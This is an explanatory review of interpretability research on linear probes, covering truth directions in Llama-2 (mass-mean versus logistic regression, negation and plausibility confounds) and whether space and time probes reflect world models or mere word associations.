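| Statement | True? | Association | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in the United States | yes | strong | (0, 2) |
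| Chicago is in Canada | no | weak | (0, −2) |
| Chicago is not in Canada | yes | weak | (2, 0) |
| Chicago is not in the United States | no | strong | (−2, 0) |

The ordinary statements separate vertically and the negated ones horizontally, although truth always lies along (1, 1). A probe fitted only on the ordinary statements uses the vertical direction, so it scores both negated statements zero. Fitting on all four statements cancels the association, because the average true activation is (1, 1) and the average false one is (−1, −1). The line between these averages is the truth direction.

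The angle between the two separating axes depends on the relative strength of the two features. If truth contributes a vector of length s and association contributes one of length r at right angles to it, the dot product of the axes (multiplying their matching components and adding the results) is proportional to s² − r². The axes are therefore at right angles when the features are equally strong, point in more nearly opposite directions when truth is weaker, and point in more similar directions when truth is stronger.

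In Llama-2-13B, the axes for the cities and negated-cities datasets are opposite at layer 6, roughly perpendicular at layer 11 and aligned at layer 15. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first computes something like "close association" and then a more abstract feature that matches truth in both datasets. Lennart Bürger and colleagues later gave a related account, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarizes. In it, truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace with a separate direction for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

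### The mass-mean probe

The usual way to fit a linear probe for a yes-or-no property is logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the correct labels as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark argue that this can produce an accurate probe that points in the wrong direction. They propose a simpler method, in which the direction runs from the average activation of the false statements, μ⁻, to the average activation of the true ones, μ⁺:

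θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The mass-mean probe first subtracts the dataset's average from every activation. It then scores each resulting activation x by θᵀx, the sum of x's entries weighted by θ, and a positive score means "true". Building the probe requires computing only two averages, with no optimization.

Suppose that truth lies along (1, 0), with true statements centered on (1, 0) and false ones on (−1, 0). A second feature, unrelated to truth, lies along (1, 1). It might be how familiar the city is. It varies from statement to statement with a variance of 1, and each number also has a little noise of its own, with a variance of 0.1. The covariance matrix, which records how the two numbers vary together among statements with the same truth value, is then

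Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]]

The mass-mean direction is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. It is a mediocre classifier because familiarity also changes the first number. If the variation follows a bell curve, the direction classifies about 83 percent of statements correctly.

A better classifier corrects for the second feature by multiplying θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix:

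Σ⁻¹θ = (1/0.21) × [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] × (2, 0) ≈ (10.5, −9.5)

The new direction is proportional to (1.1, −1), which is nearly perpendicular to (1, 1). Familiarity therefore hardly affects the score, and accuracy rises to about 99 percent, even though the direction is now 42 degrees away from the truth direction.

Logistic regression gives the corrected direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹θ on average when the data are bell-shaped and true and false statements have the same covariance. They stretch the space so that the points vary equally in all directions. By symmetry, the best direction in the stretched space joins the average of the true statements to the average of the false ones, and undoing the stretch turns that direction into Σ⁻¹θ.

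The correction is specific to the dataset it came from. In a second, hypothetical dataset, truth still lies along (1, 0) but the distracting feature lies along (1, −1). The plain mass-mean probe again gets 83 percent right, but the corrected probe falls to about 70 percent because its direction, (1.1, −1), is nearly parallel to the distracting feature. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the corrected probe only to test held-out statements from its own dataset, and the plain probe everywhere else. The choice matters even more when they push activations along a direction to change the model's answers, because pushing along (1.1, −1) changes the second feature along with the truth value.

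A theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues also supports the difference of averages. It shows that if two groups have the same average activation, no weighted sum of an activation's components can predict which group it belongs to better than a constant guess. A linear probe therefore can't learn anything about truth if true and false statements have the same average activation.

The evidence that mass-mean probes transfer better is weaker than the argument that they should. Marks and Tegmark first reported that mass-mean probes did slightly better than other probes on new datasets. In the 2024 version of their paper, mass-mean probes do about as well as the others on the two larger Llama-2 models and worse on the smallest. *How well do truth probes generalise*, an independent test on the chat version of Llama-2-13B, gave them more support, finding that correcting for covariance helped on the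 dataset used for fitting but hurt on others. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared methods on other models and found that logistic regression was among the most accurate and mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate.

### From numbers to Spanish

A high score on held-out statements from the same dataset proves little, and for number comparisons it proves almost nothing. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, fitted classifiers to the wording of the statements alone, using short runs of letters and words and no language model. They scored near chance on most of the datasets, but 0.99 on "larger than" and 0.97 on "smaller than". In "x is larger than y", the words "than fifty" count in favor of truth and "than ninety" count against it, so a classifier can score well just by adding up word weights.

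Such tricks shouldn't work on statements about a different subject, so Marks and Tegmark fitted probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes fitted on "larger than" and "smaller than" together classified over 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, whichever method they used. One of the methods, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which statements and their opposites lie far apart, without using the labels.

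For four of these transfers, Garg compared the published mass-mean accuracies with what wording alone could achieve.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller than | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

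The top row is the paper's best evidence for a general truth direction. The size of a number and the association between a Spanish word and its translation are each useful for only one of the two topics. If the model had only features like these, a probe fitted on one topic should do no better than chance on the other. It does better, so it must have found something that correlates with truth in both.

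The bottom two rows show how badly a probe can do when it is trained on statements without their opposites. In the 13B model, a probe trained on "larger than" statements gets 93 percent of the "smaller than" statements wrong, which is consistent with the opposite axes in the plots. It has learned something closer to "the larger number comes first". In the 70B model, a probe trained the same way gets 55 percent right, barely above chance, even though the axes line up in the plots. A probe trained on ordinary city statements also does worse on negated ones in the 70B model than in the 13B model. A bigger model may have a clearer truth direction, but training a probe on only one kind of statement still doesn't isolate it.

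Adding the opposite statements mostly fixes this. For cities, nearly all the improvement is on the negated translations, so the probe may only have learned to handle "not". The gain from adding "smaller than" to "larger than" is harder to explain this way, because it extends to datasets that contain no comparisons. The correlated-features explanation predicts this gain, since pairing the statements cancels out the size of the numbers and leaves truth. However, Marks noted in the discussion of the independent test that adding negated statements usually made probes of the 13B model a little worse on ordinary statements.

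Probes on the 13B and 70B models transfer better on average than those on the 7B model. This result was not guaranteed, because larger models store more facts but could have stored them in separate, unrelated formats. Marks and Tegmark infer that small models represent mostly surface features, larger ones represent intermediate notions such as "accurate factual recall", and the largest may represent something as abstract as truth.

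Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 24 probe accuracies on Llama-2-13B with the published ones, and the largest gap was 10.5 percentage points. *How well do truth probes generalise* is a much larger study, with about 1,500 probes from eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets included news topics, reviews and exam questions, turned into right and wrong answers. The study tested each probe on new datasets and measured how much it recovered of the accuracy achieved by probes fitted directly on them. From about the thirteenth layer up, 36 percent of the probes recovered more than 80 percent of that accuracy. The best was a mass-mean probe fitted on a task of sorting Wikipedia entries by topic, which recovered 92.8 percent on average.

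Most probes did not transfer well by that standard, and they tended to transfer best between datasets from the same paper. A shared truth direction would explain the successes. The failures could come from other features interfering with that direction, or from several truth-like directions that are highly correlated.

### True or merely probable

True statements are often more probable as text than false ones, so a "truth direction" might only measure how plausible a sentence sounds. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of statements and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to them. The correlation is 0.95 for Spanish translations and 0.85 for cities, so on these datasets a direction for plausibility would look like a direction for truth.

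Adding "not" reverses the relationship between a statement's truth and its likelihood as text. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but "China" is still much more likely than "Japan" to follow "Beijing". The correlation is −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations, but close to zero for number comparisons.

A plausibility probe should therefore do well on ordinary translations and worse than chance on negated ones. The probes fitted on the "likely" passages roughly match this pattern. They are accurate on Spanish translations and fall below chance on datasets where the more probable statements tend to be false. But the truth probes fitted on cities and negated cities classify 96 to 99 percent of the negated translations correctly. The probes fitted on numbers are further evidence that truth probes track truth rather than plausibility, since plausibility was of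 no help in fitting them.

A linear probe can't determine truth by combining the model's separate features for association and the presence of "not", as a more elaborate version of the plausibility reading proposes. A statement here is true if the association is strong and "not" is absent, or if the association is weak and "not" is present, and no weighted sum of the two features gets more than three of the four combinations right. A probe could succeed on negated statements by reversing the association, but it would then fail on ordinary ones. For a single probe to do well on both, the model must already have combined the two features.

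The 70B probe fitted only on ordinary cities statements has an accuracy of 0.37 on negated cities, as one would expect if it had picked up a good deal of plausibility along with truth. The argument against the plausibility reading therefore holds for probes fitted on statements together with their opposites, but not for every probe that scores well on cities.

The independent test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions. Of the probes that transferred well, 94.6 percent measured something beyond likelihood, though many did worse than prompting the model for its judgment. Marks and Tegmark had found that prompting worked surprisingly poorly on their own statements. TruthfulQA is also an unreliable standard, and one reader pointed out that some of its "true" answers are outdated or disputable.

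Testing probes on negated statements distinguishes truth from probability but not from common belief, because people who know that Beijing is in China also believe it. Marks agreed when the test's author raised this point. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes fitted on simple statements carry over to logical combinations and short question answering, but cautions that they likely capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely accept.

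## The case that word associations explain the maps and timelines

A latitude probe may only measure which words a place name occurs with, just as a truth probe may only measure how plausible a sentence sounds. People use similar words to write about neighboring places, and also to write about figures from the same period. Generals of the Napoleonic Wars, for example, appear near "cavalry" and "emperor". A probe may succeed by converting these similarities into degrees or years, even if the model contains no map or timeline.

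Suppose someone counts how often "snow" and "coconut" occur in every thousand words about a city, then fits this probe:

latitude = 30 + 4 × (snow) − 6 × (coconut)

The counts below are invented.

| City | Snow | Coconut | Probe's estimate | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 8 | 0 | 62 | 60 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Colombo | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

The estimates are good, but nobody would call the counts a map, because they are about weather and food and become degrees only when combined with the fitted numbers 30, 4 and −6.

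A static word embedding compresses counts of which words occur near each other in a large collection of text. It gives each word one fixed vector, often of 300 numbers, so "Washington" has the same vector whether the sentence is about the president, the state or the capital.

If word associations alone are enough to pass the same test, then Llama-2 passing it is no evidence that the model contains anything more. This objection holds regardless of how Llama-2 works inside.

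### Maps drawn from newspapers

Researchers drew maps from word statistics long before Llama-2. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together" on 50 large American cities. They counted how often each word occurred in each paragraph of three newspapers from the mid-1990s, then compressed each word's counts to 300 numbers, a method called latent semantic analysis. They compared these numbers for each pair of city names and used a scaling algorithm to place cities with similar numbers close together on a two-dimensional map.

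The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These correlations are modest, but the algorithm used no coordinates, so the layout can't have come from a researcher's labels. For the same reason, the method can't distinguish north from south. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, which might have explained the result, so Louwerse and Zwaan repeated the test on a much larger and more varied corpus. They counted how often city names occurred within a few words of each other and got a correlation of 0.32.

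Word vectors do much better with labeled examples. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) fitted regressions from Word2Vec vectors to facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities in a public database. The regressions predicted location better than any other numeric property. For cities left out of the fitting, the distances between predicted positions correlated at 0.88 with the real distances, compared with 0.45 for the similarity of the raw vectors.

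The errors of the Word2Vec regression followed cultural similarities. It moved Central American countries towards South America and put Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, near the Seychelles and Mauritius. It also predicted countries' telephone calling codes well, because codes beginning with 2 are mostly African and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European. It failed on ISO numeric country codes, which roughly follow alphabetical order. Word2Vec presumably has no representation of the telephone system, so the calling codes are a clear case of a property that can be decoded only because it correlates with something else.

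In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017) used a linear map from word embeddings to place 316 test cities on a globe. The median error ranged from 1,159 to 3,086 kilometers depending on the embedding, compared with about 10,000 for random placement. Latent semantic analysis, a method from the 1990s, gave the best result. The average error of GloVe, another standard embedding, fell from 2,604 to 2,044 kilometers when its training text grew from 6 billion to 840 billion words. The worst errors involved cities that share a name with a better-known person, such as Kobe (basketball player Kobe Bryant) and Bismarck (the German chancellor).

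Early language models were not clearly better than Word2Vec. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) compared Word2Vec with GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa on 3,527 cities. With a linear probe, Word2Vec beat every model except the larger BERT, and average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometers. Because the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller ones, Liétard and colleagues inferred that the statistics of text contained more geography than these models had captured.

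Gurnee and Tegmark cite this literature but set most of it aside, saying that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. That describes the newspaper study fairly, but Gupta and colleagues used 1,645 cities and found a correlation of 0.88. None of the earlier researchers, however, tested word vectors on the places and people that Gurnee and Tegmark used, so nobody knew how much of Llama-2's score such vectors could reproduce.

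### Control tasks

Researchers who probed for grammar had already asked whether a probe finds the answer in the activations or learns the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this by giving the same probe a meaningless task. In their main example, the real task was labeling each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. Activations can't encode such labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label.

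On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 97.2 percent of the real labels right and 71.2 percent of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but the second gave higher selectivity, perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first.

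*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are poor imitations of language tasks. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the paper concludes that the best solution is pure memorization.

The usual control for maps is too easy to pass. If every place gets a random location, a probe can't predict the location of a name it was not fitted on, so the control score is about zero whether or not the model has a map. Liétard and colleagues used a control of this kind, shuffling the coordinates among the cities. This rules out luck, but not a probe that memorizes one position per country. A stricter control would move whole countries, putting all Finnish towns in the South Pacific and all Ecuadorian ones in Siberia. A probe that relies on unrelated country markers would learn this scrambled map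 as easily as the real one.

### The same probes on plain word vectors

As a different kind of control, Barenholtz kept the task and the probe but replaced the language model with static embeddings. In the current version of his 2026 paper, he used Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of world places and historical figures, with the same training and test split. He averaged the word vectors of each name and fitted ridge regressions to the averages. The table gives his R² on the test items alongside Gurnee and Tegmark's published scores for Llama-2-7B.

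| Representation | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

An early version of the paper reported scores of up to 0.87 for word vectors, but it used only 100 cities, which Barenholtz had picked himself, and tested on about 20 of them. The newer scores are lower but far more reliable, because they come from almost 7,000 test places and more than 7,000 historical figures.

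To find out what a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for words that are more similar to place names the further east, west, north or south the places are. Eastern place names are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones are closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Southern names are closer to "dengue" and "madagascar". The northern words, which include "theorem" and "xerox", have no obvious connection to the north, and he doesn't try to interpret them.

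No single word's similarity correlates above 0.45 with latitude or longitude, so a probe must combine many weak signals. Country names matter most, but removing the 20 directions they mainly occupy lowered GloVe's R² for latitude only from 0.47 to about 0.38.

Word vectors therefore reproduce over half of Llama-2's score for places and between half and three quarters of its score for years of death. The rest may arise because Llama-2 processes a name as a whole, while the tokens of an unusual name mean little separately. But when Barenholtz averaged Llama-2's own input vectors over all the tokens of a name, he got only 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death. These scores are about the same as those of the static embeddings, so most of Llama-2's advantage over them must come from what its layers compute.

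A defender of the map can also use this result as support. If text itself places neighboring locations close together, a model that learns this arrangement has learned some geography, and GloVe has too, though more crudely. The source of the arrangement doesn't settle whether it is a map. The comparison does show that a good score alone is not evidence of anything more than word associations, and Barenholtz concludes only this. He does not claim that language models lack world models.

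### When the name is already resolved

A word vector for "Washington" mixes a president, a state and a city, while a language model may be able to distinguish them when given a longer name. To avoid this problem, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has vectors for the subjects of Wikipedia articles as well as for words. Each vector is still fixed, but the city of Bismarck and the chancellor have separate ones. Vectors for article subjects exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the figures, and the table covers only those items.

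| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, words averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For years of death, the entity vectors and Llama-2 differ in R² by less than the margin of error. This is the best evidence that word associations could produce the timeline. For places, the entity vectors close well over half the gap between averaged words and Llama-2.

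The entity vectors do worse on distance, with a median error more than three times that of Llama-2. Pythia-2.8B, an open model with fewer than half as many parameters as Llama-2, has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half the median error. This is possible because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad estimates can outweigh many good ones. Errors of 20, 20, 20 and 20 degrees have almost the same sum of squares as errors of 5, 5, 5 and 39, but the medians are 20 and 5. The language models probably place most names fairly precisely and a few on the wrong continent, while the entity vectors place nearly all of them imprecisely.

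The comparison also favors the entity vectors in two ways. Each vector is already matched to the correct place or person, which a language model has to work out from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place list. On the other hand, Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is why it beats Pythia, which was trained on 300 billion. Barenholtz therefore presents the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations are enough for most of the score once someone has settled what a name refers to, not as a fair competitor.

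### How far the right country gets a probe

The score itself is part of the problem. Guessing each country's average position already beats the probes on Llama-2, because the variance of latitude has two parts:

total variance = variance between countries + variance within countries

Differences between countries account for 96 percent of the variance in latitude and 97 percent in longitude. Knowing exactly where each town lies within its country could therefore add at most 0.04 to R². R² almost entirely measures whether the probe gets the country right, and word associations are good at identifying the country because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

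Barenholtz then replaced each of the probe's estimates with the average estimate for the place's true country. This throws away everything the probe had found out about positions within countries, yet R² for Llama-2-7B rose, from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Within countries, then, the probe's estimates were mostly noise. (The step also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country, which accounts for some of the rise.)

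Llama-2 looks better within continents, where its latitude estimates have a correlation of 0.80 with the true values, compared with 0.33 for GloVe. Most of this correlation again comes from information about the country, because the predictor that uses only country averages reaches 0.92.

The same analysis proves less about the timeline. A predictor given only the century of someone's death scores 1.00, as it would on almost any long timeline. If deaths were spread evenly over 29 centuries, the variance within centuries would be 1/29² of the total, or about 0.1 percent. A century is also just a range of years, whereas borders have an origin that is independent of latitude. It is more informative that Llama-2's estimates hardly order people within a century, with a correlation of 0.12. But with a median error of 95 years over the full list, they could hardly do better. The weak ordering is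 a sign that the timeline is coarse, which doesn't show that it is made of separate markers.

### Taking the country out of the activations

A stronger test is to remove the word associations from Llama-2's activations and measure how well a probe still works. Barenholtz fitted a linear map that predicts each activation from the static vector for the same name, then subtracted the prediction. The prediction accounted for at most a third of the activations' variance, but subtracting it lowered R² for places from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Subtracting an equal share of variance along random directions, or using static vectors for the wrong places, made almost no difference.

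This shows that Llama-2 and the word vectors share most of what the probe uses. Both contain information about countries, so the shared part might be only that. Barenholtz therefore removed the country information directly. In effect, he subtracted the average activation for each country's places from the activation for each of those places. He then fitted a new probe on what remained, and R² fell to 0.01 or less.

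R² would have collapsed even if Llama-2 had a perfect map, so the collapse is not decisive. If the model stored the exact latitude of every town, subtracting the country averages would leave only each town's distance north or south of its country's average. A probe could then explain only the variance within countries, which is 4 percent of the total, so R² would fall to 0.04.

The order of places within each country distinguishes the two possibilities. After the subtraction, the correlation between estimated and true positions within countries would be about 0 if the activations held only country markers, and 1 if they held exact coordinates. For Llama-2-7B it was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. These correlations also explain the tiny R², since squaring 0.55 gives about 0.30, and 30 percent of the remaining 4 percent is roughly 0.01.

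Before the subtraction, the correlations were only 0.35 and 0.23. They rose because nearly all the squared error for a worldwide probe lies in the differences between countries, and the weights that best separate countries are poor at ordering towns within one. With those differences removed, the probe can be fitted to order the towns. The weak ordering was therefore partly a fault of the original probe, which recovered less local geography than Llama-2's activations contain. Gurnee and Tegmark's American dataset also supports this, since a probe fitted only on places in the United States reached an R² of 0.80 on the same model.

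Local geography may still consist of markers for states and provinces. Large countries contribute most of the variance within countries, and knowing that a town is in Texas or Maine narrows down its location considerably. Some entries name the state. To test how much of the ordering could be explained by word associations, Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors predicted beyond the country. The correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, whereas removing the same amount of variance at random left them at 0.54 and 0.52.

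Averaged word vectors therefore explain only part of the ordering within countries. The rest is the best evidence in the re-analysis that Llama-2 has finer geographic information than simple word associations supply. This information isn't necessarily a coordinate system, since Llama-2 may just have learned which province an obscure town belongs to.

The timeline has no such remainder. Removing the century left a correlation of 0.13 within centuries, and removing the static associations as well reduced it to 0.03.

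### Leaving out a continent

When items are split randomly into training and test sets, every country with many entries appears in both, so the probe never has to place anything in a region missing from its training data. Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving one continent at a time out of the training data. The table gives the median errors, in degrees of latitude and longitude, for the continent left out and for a random split.

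| Left out | GloVe | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| Nothing (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Llama-2 does better than GloVe in most rows, but its map is still badly wrong. With the typical error for the Americas, a town at 90 degrees west would land at about 62 degrees east, near the Urals. That is roughly the middle of the four continents that remained in the training set, where a probe would put places whose markers it had never learned to use. The entity vectors also fail, with an R² over all five continents of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude, compared with −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2. On this test, Llama-2 therefore has no consistent advantage over fixed associations.

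Leaving out a continent is a much harder test than leaving out a country, which may explain why the result seems to conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark's. Their probes did much better than chance on left-out countries.

If a probe is trained without any French towns, whatever those towns share with towns in Belgium, Spain and Italy still helps it place them in the right part of the world. Most of this help is lost when the training data leaves out all of Europe.

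Leaving out one country rarely removes a whole range of longitudes, but leaving out the Americas does, along with nearly a third of the places. Latitude is less affected because most latitudes occur on several continents. For Asia, the typical error in latitude is only 6.5 degrees.

The two tests also use different measures. A country that is placed 2,000 kilometers from its true location still gets a good proximity error if most of the world is farther away, whereas R² penalizes the square of the distance.

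A probe can therefore succeed on held-out countries by using regional word associations, and it can fail on held-out continents even if Llama-2 has a map. A probe on Llama-2-7B has 4,096 weights per coordinate, and fitting sets them to whatever values work best on the training places. If strong regional markers predict longitude in Asia, Africa, Europe and Oceania better than a weaker global direction does, the probe will rely on the markers and then fail in the Americas, even though the global direction exists. The test counts against such a direction being the main way Llama-2 encodes location, but it can't rule out that one exists.

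Time is easier in this respect, because a period can be missing from the middle of the timeline. The table shows the errors for each fifth of the historical figures when Barenholtz left that fifth out.

| Deaths left out | GloVe, median error (years) | Llama-2-7B, median error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 935 BC to 1150 | 644 | 509 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 174 | 133 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 156 | 108 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 183 | 97 |
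| 1815 to 2021 | 398 | 337 |
| Nothing (random split) | 174 | 101 |

When one of the three middle periods is left out of training, the probe still has examples from before and after it, and its errors on Llama-2 are close to those under a random split. It fails on the first and last periods, where it has to extrapolate. GloVe shows the same pattern with larger errors, so interpolation doesn't require more than word associations. The words associated with someone who died in 1500 will overlap partly with those for people of the 1300s and partly with those for people of the 1600s.

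Over all five periods, Llama-2 has an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while every static representation scores below zero. The entity vectors, which matched Llama-2 when all periods were in the training set, score −0.27. This modestly favors the language models, whose ordering of the past carries over to periods left out of the training set better than fixed associations do.

Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, while Gurnee and Tegmark got their best scores from a model with ten times as many parameters. A larger model might have a more unified map. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test provides little evidence of this, since the proximity error for left-out countries was 0.170 in the smallest Llama-2 and 0.164 in the largest. But results for countries don't show how well the largest model would do on a left-out continent.

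## The case that a world model must support inference

Word associations may explain how locations and dates got into Llama-2's activations, but they don't explain what the model can do with them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made this argument in October 2023. Marcus values a world model because it can be used for new purposes, such as navigation, robotics or computer graphics. Someone with a map of the United States can tell that Newark isn't out at sea. Someone who understands maps in general can use a map of an invented world to work out whether travelling from one kingdom to another requires crossing a third. A formula that gives roughly the right coordinates for Newark doesn't guarantee either ability.

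Marcus also repeated a sarcastic comparison by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who treated Google Search as if it had a model of physics. Far more web pages presumably mention a glass falling down than a glass falling up, so counting search hits would often give the right answer about falling objects. But nobody would let such counts guide a household robot, because they reflect what people write about, which only sometimes matches the physical world. The comparison is inexact because a hit count answers one question, while Llama-2's activation for a name is an internal state that later layers could use for many questions, and the dispute is over whether they do.

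Marcus drew wider conclusions that have not held up. He thought systems built on correlations could not reliably support inference on new questions, and he doubted ChatGPT could give the number of white bishops left 37 moves into a chess game. Language models have since solved long-open problems in mathematics, with proofs that software has checked. But today's models are far more capable than Llama-2 and often work through a problem in many written steps, so their success doesn't show that Llama-2 used the locations it represented for anything.

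### Davis's test

Davis noticed that a fair number of North American cities appear in the Atlantic on Gurnee and Tegmark's world map. He proposed asking the model how far one of these cities is from a correctly placed city, and checking whether the answer fits the misplaced position. He would bet "very long odds" that it doesn't, and he would count a mismatch as evidence that the model isn't using the map.

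Suppose that the probe puts Boston at 45° W instead of 71° W. The distances would change as follows.

| From Boston to | True distance | Distance from the misplaced position |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 2,840 km | 4,930 km |
| Lisbon | 5,140 km | 3,040 km |

A model that relied on the misplaced position would put Boston closer to Lisbon than to Denver.

Nobody seems to have published this test, though several studies come close. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) covers half of the test. It prompts a model for the distances between cities, turns the answers into a two-dimensional map, and fits that map to the known coordinates of all but one city to predict where the last one lies. Comparing this map with a probe's map of the same model would be a large-scale version of Davis's test. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024) studies comparisons such as whether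 one place lies farther north than another. A formula using five components of the final activation predicted the yes-or-no result almost perfectly for years of birth and death, and less well for latitude. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) responded to the objection that the evidence is only correlational by intervening on two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo.

If someone ran Davis's test and he won his bet, the result would still be ambiguous, because the probe itself makes errors. Fitting by least squares pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of the training places, most of which lie east of the Atlantic. Suppose the average longitude is 10° E and the probe, given the activation for an obscure town at 75° W, moves only 70 percent of the way from the average to the town. Its estimate is then 10 − 0.7 × 85, or about 50° W, which is in mid-ocean. The probe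 could make this error even if the model doesn't represent the town as being at sea. Gurnee and Tegmark's results for countries left out of the probe's training data also suggest this, since the probe got their relative positions roughly right and their absolute positions wrong.

Davis said that anyone who dismissed a failed test would have to explain why, and this is a reasonable explanation. But if the probe's positions aren't the model's, the published map partly shows the probe's errors, and nobody has yet seen the map that the model is supposed to have.

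A positive result would also be inconclusive, because the model might confuse an American town with its English namesake. That confusion would move the probe's estimate of the town's location east and change the distance the model states, without one causing the other. Ruling this out requires changing the activation and checking whether the stated distance changes too.

Marcus applied a human standard, remarking that no competent person would imagine dozens of cities far out in the Atlantic. But people's mental maps also have systematic errors. Many assume that San Diego lies west of Reno because California lies west of Nevada, when it actually lies to the east. *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this kind of error in language models. A model that relied on markers for states would be prone to such errors, but people make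 them too, and few would conclude that people have no mental map.

Gurnee and Tegmark also reply by claiming less in the 2024 version of their paper. They write that their representations of space and time "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model in their own right", and that they conjecture but do not show that a fuller model is built on them. Marcus's objection was fair against the earlier version's claim of "literal world models".

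### What each definition would license

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term has no precise definition, and a survey, *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024), divides the field into work on internal representation and work on predicting the future. The main meanings used in the dispute range from a static map to a simulator, and each supports a different claim.

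| Sense | What researchers must show | What they may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Static map | A simple formula recovers locations from activations | The activations contain approximate locations |
| Learned map | No equally simple formula recovers them from the input | The model's layers worked the locations out |
| Causal map | Changing the encoded location changes the output as expected | The model uses the locations for some answers |
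| Coherent model | Answers to different questions fit a single state of the world | The model can be trusted on new questions about that world |
| Simulator | The model predicts the results of actions | The model can support planning |

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the least demanding definition. Under it, a network has a world model if a simple formula can recover a simplified copy of the world from its activations, whether or not the network can simulate anything.

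Li and colleagues cite Gurnee and Tegmark's result as one that might not meet the condition that a world model be learned, because statistics on which words occur together already contain rough geography. Barenholtz later partly addressed this concern by showing that probes score much lower on Llama-2's input vectors than on its activations.

Their example of the causal condition is a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracks whether a review is favorable. Fixing that neuron's value made the network write positive or negative text, depending on the value chosen. In general-purpose systems, they suspect researchers will find at most "local" world models, which operate only for some kinds of input.

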